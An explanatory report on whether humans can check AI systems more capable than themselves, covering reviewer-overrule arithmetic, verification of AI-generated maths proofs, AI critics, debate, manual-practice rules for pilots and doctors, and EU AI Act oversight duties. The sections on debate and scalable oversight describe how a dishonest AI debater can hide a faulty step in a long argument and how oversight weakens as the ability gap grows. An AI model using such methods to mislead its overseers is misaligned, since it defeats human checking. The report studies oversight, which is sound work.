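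The last column shows the accuracy a reviewer could achieve by overruling the system only when it is wrong. Even the weaker reviewer could raise accuracy from 95 to 98.5 per cent, so a weak reviewer's disagreements are still useful. The hard part is telling the correct objections from the incorrect ones. In the first row, overruling improves the results only if the reviewer is more than 4.75 times (19 ÷ 4) as likely to overrule when the system is wrong as when it is right. A reviewer who overrules in three of the four disagreements where they are right and two of the 19 where they are wrong raises accuracy to 96 per cent. If they wrongly overrule five times instead of two, accuracy falls to 93 per cent. The required ratio is about 8 for the reviewer with 70 per cent accuracy, and about 25 for a system with 99 per cent accuracy.

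These sums count all errors as equally bad. Suppose that in all 23 disagreements the system sees no fracture and the reviewer sees one, and that missing a fracture does ten times as much harm as treating one that isn't there. Overruling the system every time then causes 19 units of harm and prevents 40. A hospital could reasonably accept lower accuracy to reduce harm, though a second scan would be a better way to settle the disagreements.

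### What can make review worthwhile

Reviewers can do better than these averages if they know when they are likely to be right. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time on every kind of case, reviewers should overrule it only on the kinds of case they get right more often than that. A doctor who gets 80 per cent of all scans right might get 99 per cent of wrist fractures right because she sees them every week. When she and the system disagree about a wrist, the odds are about five to one in her favour (0.99 × 0.05 against 0.01 × 0.95). But if wrists are also easy for the system and it gets 99.9 per cent of them right, the odds are about ten to one against her.

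A checker who is less skilled than a system can still catch its mistakes by knowing something it doesn't. A bank's software may reject a loan because the applicant's income fell last year, while the clerk knows the applicant was on parental leave and has returned to work. The clerk can be right to object even if she is much worse than the software at predicting who will repay. Companies can reduce this advantage by giving the software more records, but some facts will still come up only in conversation.

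It also helps if the reviewer and the system make different kinds of error. If the same blurred scans mislead both, they might both be wrong in three cases out of 100 instead of one. The reviewer could then correct only two of the system's five errors, and would be wrong in 17 of the 19 cases where they disagreed. If they never made the same error, the reviewer could in principle correct all five. A hospital may therefore gain more from a reviewer who notices different things than from one who is slightly more accurate but makes the same mistakes as the system.

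Finally, some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 gives 8,051 with one multiplication. A reviewer can be almost certain that such an answer is right even if they could never have found it themselves.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, which they call augmentation. But it scored 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone, so they found no average synergy, their term for the combination doing better than both.

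The average covers two kinds of case, which differed as the disagreement calculation would predict. Combining people with the AI tended to improve on the people's results when the people were better, but to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. Much of the earlier research had tried to improve the combination by showing people explanations or the AI's confidence, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of task and which partner was better mattered more.

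The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested older and narrower systems than people use now. The meta-analysis is therefore weaker evidence of how much people can add to current systems than of how often they failed to improve on earlier ones that outperformed them.

Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems in *HealthBench*, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They asked doctors to write ideal replies, sometimes giving them a model's replies to improve on. Doctors improved somewhat on replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but on average they could not improve on replies from its April 2025 models. However, another AI model graded the replies, and few doctors have much practice writing chatbot replies.

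The diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues had a similar result. Doctors did better with AI than without it, which is clear augmentation, but on average they did not outscore the AI alone, so there was no sign of synergy.

In both tests, the doctor and the AI read the same text, which removed one of the main reasons to keep a reviewer. A doctor in a clinic can get information the AI lacks by examining the patient, noticing that he is short of breath, or asking his daughter what he has eaten. The tests therefore show that doctors add little when they have only the AI's information, but not how much they add when they have their own. Other studies cannot settle this either. In the study of ear images, professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's advice, a much larger share than in the fracture example. But with several possible diagnoses, the AI and the professor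 could both be wrong, so that figure alone does not show whether rejecting the advice helped.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The difference between output that is easy to check and output that is not is unusually clear in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with claimed solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. OpenAI published the model's internal reasoning for only ten of the solved problems.

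Some of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. Checking the steps this way doesn't require understanding why the proof works or being as good at mathematics as its author. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one and that the proof has no gaps or added assumptions.

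At first, 127 of the 372 solved problems had such code, or about a third. By late November it covered about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human readers. The company warns in its notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

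Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found them, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

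Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that OpenAI's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. That is some evidence, but he was writing soon after the release, when nobody could have read more than a fraction of the papers closely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

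Some papers are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the release and could not understand it. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". An expert who cannot follow a proof can neither accept it nor point to a mistake in it. Bainbridge asked that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer use methods they can follow. These papers fail that test, even though their readers have as much time as they like.

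Human review worked better for the most celebrated result in the release, a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked through the proof within two weeks. It introduced no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that two of them had pioneered. Few of the other 371 problems are likely to get as much attention from such well-prepared people.

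### A correct theorem with an unchecked explanation

A Lean proof can also give readers too much confidence in the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI model a faulty proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the kernel accepted it even though the original argument was wrong.

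Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company had released in September with a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives (repeated rates of change) of a function, while the closest theorem in the code requires five. The code therefore does not establish the estimate in the paper. They concluded that the Lean check had not shown the paper's proof to be right, but they did not claim that the proof was wrong. They also argue that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it does not show how often a careful translation of a real paper goes wrong.

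The mismatch probably does not threaten the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the researchers, thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate step from the paper still have to check that step themselves.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an even larger proof. He said that he and the AI model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and he released 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he did not publish Claude's attempts at a readable version because they came to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person working full-time would need about 20 years to read them.

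Lean experts nevertheless took only a day to certify the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of these programs have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled the code's 175,187 modules and examined the axioms behind the theorems, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*.

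Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is true as long as the experts read the statement of the theorem correctly, which a person can manage. The experts could therefore check a proof that no person could produce or even read. They could not yet explain why the hypothesis is true, and the mathematician James Maynard thinks someone still has to find the essential ideas in the code.

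Checking an AI's proof is much harder when outsiders can't test it. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics, but the company withheld the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times, five physicists were deciding what to do with the proof and wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can rely only on the company's word and the physicists' judgement.

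### Help from AI critics

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. Researchers have tried to make other output easier to check by having a second AI look for flaws in it, because a person who cannot find an error may still recognise it when it is pointed out. In the polynomial example, a reader who cannot factorise might accept the faulty proof. If a critic suggests trying x = 0, the reader can see that the polynomial gives 1 while the supposed factors multiply to −1.

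In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But it also described bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. So the human reviewers still helped, even though they were worse at finding bugs, because they could reject some of the false reports.

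Bastounis and colleagues also used an AI critic. They told it which part of the Navier-Stokes paper worried them, and in under three and a half minutes it reported that the paper used four derivatives while the code used five. They could confirm this by comparing the two passages. But the critic's task was much easier than searching the whole paper for an unknown fault, because they already knew where to direct it.

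A critic's verdict is much less useful when it gives the reader nothing to check. The mathematician whose colleague gave up on one of OpenAI's papers asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, about the release. She recounts in the ACS article that it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That could mean the result was wrong or the older model couldn't follow it, and a reader who can't follow the proof either has no way to tell which.

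### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page lease lets a tenant leave early. One system argues that clause 14 allows it. The other replies that clause 88 cancels clause 14 for this type of tenant. The judge can read two clauses instead of 300 pages. If the second system has misquoted clause 88, the first has an incentive to point that out.

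The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues showed that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle far harder questions through debate than by reading one side's argument. Real debaters are not perfect, and style may sway a real judge.

The first experiments with people were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments that people had written, and neither side could reply to the other.

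Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their AI debaters could read a story and quote from it. The judges, who could not see the story, had to choose between two answers. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI models improved as judges from 48 to 76 per cent.

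In that experiment, however, the judges mainly lacked information, and the quotations supplied some of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Those tasks are closer to the situation of someone checking a system better than themselves.

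Debate can also fail when the honest side knows that an answer is wrong but cannot show where. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can present a long argument in which each step looks reasonable. If the honest debater cannot find the faulty step, the judge has no short dispute to settle. A very long proof without a formal check poses the same difficulty, even if nobody intended to deceive.

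### Who checks the critic?

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system fails, and she acknowledged that operators might need "alarms on alarms" for rare faults. The same question applies to AI critics, because the reviewer must now judge the critic as well as the system.

A critic can still help a weak reviewer. Suppose the fracture system makes five errors in 100 scans. A critic flags four of them, but also flags 9.5 of the 95 correct answers. The reviewer examines only the 13.5 flagged scans and judges them with 80 per cent accuracy. They correct 3.2 errors and introduce 1.9 new ones, so accuracy rises from 95 to 96.3 per cent. Without the critic, the same reviewer lowered accuracy to 80 per cent by overruling the system whenever they disagreed. The critic helps because about 30 per cent of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all answers.

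The benefit disappears if the reviewer judges fewer than about 70 per cent of the flags correctly. A reviewer who has lost skill could fall below that level, and so could an expert faced with convincing false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the critic's. If the critic misleads reviewers in the cases it gets wrong, they will correct fewer errors and add more.

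Adding more AI systems does not necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. It used games to measure how often the overseer succeeds as the gap in ability grows. When the strongest system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger chess player is expected to score about 91 per cent, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and 10 per cent of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. Games are a rough substitute for real work, but these results support Bainbridge's expectation that checking gets harder as the gap widens, even when other machines do part of it.

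Unlike a language model, a proof checker applies fixed rules, and a cleverer author does not make those rules harder to apply. Several groups can write their own checkers and compare the results, as they did with the Riemann proof. People still have to trust some software, but far less than they would if another language model had read and approved the 250,000 pages.

Some office work has part of this advantage. A program can add up the figures in an AI's financial report, and a reviewer can open each case cited in a legal memo. Neither check will show whether the report omits an important risk or the memo relies on the wrong argument. An employer who uses an AI critic for those judgements can learn how often it is wrong only by testing it on past examples with known outcomes, and new work may differ from those examples.

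## Required practice without automation

When AI systems critique work, people still have to decide which objections are right, and people who have lost skill will get more of those decisions wrong. Bainbridge suggested preserving operators' skills by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This is a form of unassisted practice, meaning scheduled work, real or simulated, with the automation off. Aviation regulators now encourage similar practice, and some doctors want hospitals to introduce practice without AI.

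### What a simulator can teach

Bainbridge expected some readers to find her suggestion "laughable", presumably because their plants were too valuable or too dangerous to run by hand for practice. She wrote that companies with such plants must provide simulators instead. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, if the readings settle into a telltale pattern and the operator has time to wait for it. People need a simulator with changing readings to learn faults that appear only as changes over time, and a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

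A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. An instructor can help by introducing rare events without warning the trainee. Written procedures are not enough because they cannot cover every possibility, and companies keep operators partly to handle what the procedures leave out. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

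### Advice and legal duties in aviation

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand. Its safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraged airlines to let pilots practise on ordinary flights when the workload was low. A later alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), encouraged pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain would decide when this was sensible, considering weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience.

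The FAA also advised airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. A quota is easy to check, but pilots could meet it by flying manually only in easy conditions, or feel pressure to fly manually at a bad time near the end of the month.

Airlines do not have to follow any of this advice. The FAA's *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* describes such alerts as a way to inform airlines and make recommendations. The agency's longer guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats much of the advice and states that it does not have the force of law. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, also marked the recommendations in its revised bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), as not mandatory.

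US airlines do have a legal duty to train pilots in particular manual exercises. Under section 121.423 of the federal regulations, which appears online as eCFR's *Pilots*, every airline pilot must practise these in an advanced simulator:

- flying slowly, just above the speed at which the aircraft would stall
- flying without reliable airspeed readings
- departing and arriving on instruments
- recovering from a full stall or a dangerous attitude
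- recovering from a bounced landing

Pilots must repeat the bounced-landing exercise every 36 months and the other exercises every 24. The FAA adopted the rule in 2013 but did not require airlines to comply until March 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The unreliable-airspeed exercise addresses a training gap that investigators found after Air France 447 crashed. But the rule sets no minimum amount of manual flying on ordinary flights, so it is closer to Bainbridge's suggestion of simulator practice than to her suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

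### Whether pilots practised more

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's internal auditors examined the effect of the first alert. They found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying. Two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged it in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said the pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

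Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, so most could not have measured any change. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90 per cent of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis confirmed this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long trainees had to fly manually. A pilot who conducted official evaluations said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the risk of a mistake during the evaluation.

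The audit took place before airlines had to comply with the new simulator rule, so it cannot show whether the rule works. When the auditors recommended standards for how much practice pilots need, the FAA pointed to the rule. The auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. The FAA later proposed a survey, in *Agency Information Collection Activities*, to find out what airlines had done about the 2017 alert.

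Surveys since the audit suggest that practice remains uneven. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, only 36 per cent of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. All the European respondents said their airlines provided manual practice in simulators and on ordinary flights, but 30 per cent of all respondents admitted they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand.

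Comments in that survey help explain why encouragement may not be enough. Airlines monitor flight data automatically, and some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the monitoring will record any deviation. One respondent wrote that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. If that is common, the pilots who need practice least do most of the voluntary practice.

Practice on passenger flights can also carry a risk. According to FlightGlobal, European opponents pointed to flight data showing more unstable approaches and missed approaches at airlines that allowed such practice. The same data could be a reason for more practice, since pilots who struggle on a calm day would probably do worse in an emergency. But passengers bear some of the risk until those pilots improve.

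These audits and surveys did not test pilots before and after an airline increased manual practice. Aviation has shown that an industry can require simulator drills and allow practice in normal work, but there is much weaker evidence about how much skill this preserves.

### Practising the right thing

Pilots can also master a drill without gaining the skill it is meant to build. The FAA warned in 2022 that many compulsory manual exercises, such as an approach with one engine shut down, are so familiar that they may not reveal a pilot's underlying skill. It suggested adding unexpected tasks, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable forms. The study found that what they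 had learned in training might not carry over well to real flights.

People may also switch off the wrong part of the automation. In a 2010 study that the auditors describe, 80 per cent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet their average scores fell below the FAA's standard when they had only basic instruments, possibly because pilots often steer by hand while a display shows them where to steer. They practise moving the controls but not working out where to go. Similarly, a lawyer who drafts a clause herself after AI has listed the issues practises drafting but not spotting issues.

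Nuclear power has a stricter system of tests. Section 55.59 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires licensed reactor operators to complete a requalification programme, with a written examination, at least every 24 months and to pass an operating test every year. The programme includes emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, that almost never happen in normal work, so a short period of manual control in each shift would not prepare operators for them. Drills cannot help with failures that happen too fast for any human to respond, and Bainbridge gave a reactor as an example.

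### Proposals for AI-off practice in medicine

Two of the letters about the Polish colonoscopy study proposed similar practice for doctors. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended "deliberate AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. They also wanted hospitals to separately measure doctors' results with and without AI. The aim was to keep doctors competent in both conditions.

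Levartovsky and Kopylov were mainly concerned about trainees. They proposed periodic sessions without AI for fellows (doctors training in a specialty), structured tests of competence, and teaching on growths that are hard to recognise. They pointed out that current software does not warn doctors when they have left part of the bowel unseen or withdrawn the endoscope too quickly. A trainee who learns to respond to the software's boxes could therefore miss those parts of the job.

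Practice without AI is meant to keep experienced doctors from losing their skills (deskilling) and trainees from never acquiring them (never-skilling), so proposals for the two groups need different evidence. Trainees could learn without AI first and add it later, much as Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots training on its new A350 would spend their first simulator session flying manually. But the small Polish study by Orzeszko and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because when doctors worked without detection software, those who had trained with it found more adenomas than those who hadn't.

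Neither letter cites a trial of AI-off practice. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues proposed a slower approach, with researchers first establishing whether the effect was real and then developing ways to prevent it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has since published a curriculum on the safe and effective use of AI, as Pedersen and colleagues note. While professional societies were still preparing such guidelines, Levartovsky and Kopylov warned that there was little evidence to base them on. A society's curriculum can influence what hospitals teach, but it lacks the legal force of the rules for pilots and reactor operators.

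### How much practice is enough

The letters do not specify how often doctors should work without AI, and research on skill decay gives only a rough guide. In Tatel's analysis, having some chances to use a skill prevented most of the average monthly loss of accuracy, so a little practice may help a lot. But that average covers many tasks, and many of the participants had only recently learned the skill.

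The Polish study raises doubts about whether a small amount of practice without AI would be enough to maintain doctors' skills. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of the colonoscopies in the study without it, and their detection rate still fell. Most proposals for AI-off practice would probably involve far less unaided work than that. If AI caused the fall, working without it one day in ten may not prevent a similar decline, but if other changes at the clinics caused it, the study gives no reason to start AI-off practice.

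The schedule may also matter. If doctors carry a habit of waiting for the green box from one day to the next, isolated AI-off days might not break it, but several weeks without AI could. The experienced Norwegian doctors worked without the software for months and showed no clear loss. Researchers could compare the two schedules by having doctors perform the same number of unaided colonoscopies either spread through the year or in one block.

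### The cost of switching AI off

Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them without AI. The analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by about eight percentage points. If AI helps this doctor as much, the doctor will miss an adenoma in about four more patients a year (50 × 0.08) than if all 500 colonoscopies were done with AI.

The true number of patients with missed adenomas may be much lower. Budzyń and colleagues noted in their reply that many observational studies had found no improvement in the adenoma detection rate with AI. In the Polish clinics, the rate was only 2.9 percentage points higher with the software on, so switching it off would mean missing adenomas in one or two patients a year. At Zhou's unit in Stanford, the rate was no higher with the software, so switching it off would have caused no loss that the study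 could detect. The additional adenomas found with the software are also mostly small, and few would become cancer.

Practice is justified only if it prevents a greater loss elsewhere. Suppose that without practice the doctor's unaided detection rate would fall by six percentage points, as it did in Poland, and that practice prevents this entirely. Practice would then make up for four missed patients only if the software were unavailable for about 67 other colonoscopies a year (4 ÷ 0.06). Software that failed that often would be very unreliable, and a clinic could postpone many of those examinations until the software was working again. Practice is therefore hard to justify if its only purpose is to prepare for breakdowns.

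The case for required practice is much stronger if relying on AI also makes doctors less thorough while the software is on. Practice would then need to raise detection in the other 450 colonoscopies by only 0.9 percentage points (4 ÷ 450) to offset the detections lost in the unaided ones. The colonoscopy studies have not tested whether unaided practice improves assisted work, so this is the most important thing for a trial to measure.

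A clinic might also reduce the risk of unaided practice by hiding the software's marks at first. The doctor would search a section of bowel unaided, then see any marks while it was still possible to go back and look. This would give the doctor feedback that unaided work normally lacks, since people rarely learn what they have overlooked. But a doctor who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully, as the volunteers did in the breast-image experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues.

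In office work, the main drawback of practising without AI is the time it takes. He and colleagues cautiously estimated that AI raised a software developer's output by 46 per cent. A developer who worked without AI one day in 20 would produce about a third less on that day, or 1.6 per cent less overall. Many employers could accept that loss if the practice helped developers find serious errors.

### Why individual audits reveal little

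Van de Sande and colleagues want separate audits so that hospitals can notice when unaided performance declines. The difficulty is that ADR varies a great deal by chance. A standard formula gives the number of colonoscopies needed in each period to detect a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, the formula gives about 820 colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. A doctor who does 50 a year without AI would need more than 16 years to do 820.

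For this doctor, who does 50 colonoscopies a year, comparing one year with the next would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Even if the doctor's ability stayed the same, the yearly rate could easily fall between 16 and 40 per cent. A hospital that sent doctors for retraining after one low result would mostly be responding to chance.

Research studies have the same difficulty. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each of their two groups, which they calculated would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. The formula above gives a requirement of about 1,370 per phase, so their plan was large enough only with both groups combined. One group of the planned size would give about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the rise.

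Hospitals can learn more from the same data by pooling doctors' results. Seventeen doctors who each do 50 unaided colonoscopies a year provide 850 results, enough to detect a fall of six percentage points in their average detection rate from one year to the next, if their patients stay similar. The pooled results would not show whose performance had declined. Individual audits are better at finding doctors whose rates are always very low. One experienced Norwegian doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 11.6, 13.0 and 9.4 per cent of patients in the three phases, while the experienced group averaged about 27 per cent. This doctor's patients may have differed from the others', but a hospital would have good reason to investigate.

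### Live work, simulators and recordings

Recorded cases can reveal a loss of skill faster because the teacher already knows what is in them. Suppose the share of polyps a doctor spots in a set of video clips falls from 90 to 72 per cent, about the same relative fall as in Poland. The formula gives about 71 clips with polyps for each test, compared with 820 colonoscopies. The set would also need clips without polyps, so that doctors could not score well by reporting a polyp every time.

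| | What people practise | Feedback | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live work | The whole task in real conditions | Often late or missing | Patients or passengers may bear the cost |
| Simulator | Physical control and rare emergencies | Immediate | Expensive if it must be realistic, and people expect trouble |
| Recorded cases | Noticing and judging | Immediate | People cannot act on what they see, and may try harder than at work |

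Recordings are the best place to start for people who check finished work. A radiologist's test on old scans closely resembles the real job, and so does a programmer's review of old code with known faults. Recordings suit endoscopists less well, because a video can't show whether the doctor would have looked behind a fold. Endoscopists also need some live or simulated practice to stay skilled at bringing the whole bowel into view, although they use much of that skill when the software is on.

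Simulators have similar limits. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey that Halldale reports, called them "very forgiving" and said they lack the weather, fatigue and surprise of real flights. Airlines still have to use them for stalls and other emergencies that pilots should not practise with passengers on board.

### Which skills people can let go

People have good reason to abandon some skills. When a tool does part of a task, they can practise that part less and put the effort into other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation, and suggested that the Polish doctors might have done it.

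Comparing AI in medicine to calculators supports a different policy than comparing it to autopilots. Most adults can safely forget how to do long division, because calculators almost never make mistakes and another one is usually within reach. Pilots must keep practising because an autopilot can disconnect in flight, when the crew cannot stop and wait for help.

An organisation can decide which skills to preserve by asking whether anyone would need them to take over safely or to recognise the system's mistakes. An accountant doesn't need to add long columns by hand, but does need to notice that a total is ten times too large. A programmer may not need to remember the exact wording of every command, but someone has to understand how the program handles a customer's money. Dropping a skill is risky because people may not realise that it supports another until they have lost both. The FAA's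 guidance, for example, treats manual flying as the foundation for a pilot's other technical skills.

Employers can use planted errors to test their choice of which skills staff must practise. If reviewers who have stopped practising a skill catch as many errors as colleagues who still practise it, the skill is probably not essential for checking. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of errors caught, each group would have to review about 385 planted errors, so a company would need to combine results from many reviewers.

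Not everyone has to keep every skill. When there is time to call for help, a hospital or software company could keep a few specialists in practice and let the others rely on them. Those specialists would need to work regularly without automation. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who calls a supervisor gains nothing if the supervisor has not been practising either.

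## What the law asks of human reviewers

The law requires pilots and reactor operators to train for automation failures. Laws on AI also rely on people to step in, but they mostly describe what those people should be able to do, without requiring anyone to test whether they can.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or employer, is its deployer.

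Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override any output and stop the system safely.

A provider can build a stop button and list known weaknesses in the manual, but it cannot give a reviewer the medical knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggests that knowing about automation bias is weak protection against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It calls for the technical standards that accompany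 the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each wrongly confirmed 40 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, 16 per cent would get past both. If the same lookalikes fooled both reviewers, up to 40 per cent could. Nobody has to measure how often false matches get past both reviewers, and EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

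The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The article sets no minimum review time, but a regulator could argue that an overseer with thirty seconds for each case lacks the necessary support. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often assume that an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight.

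Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

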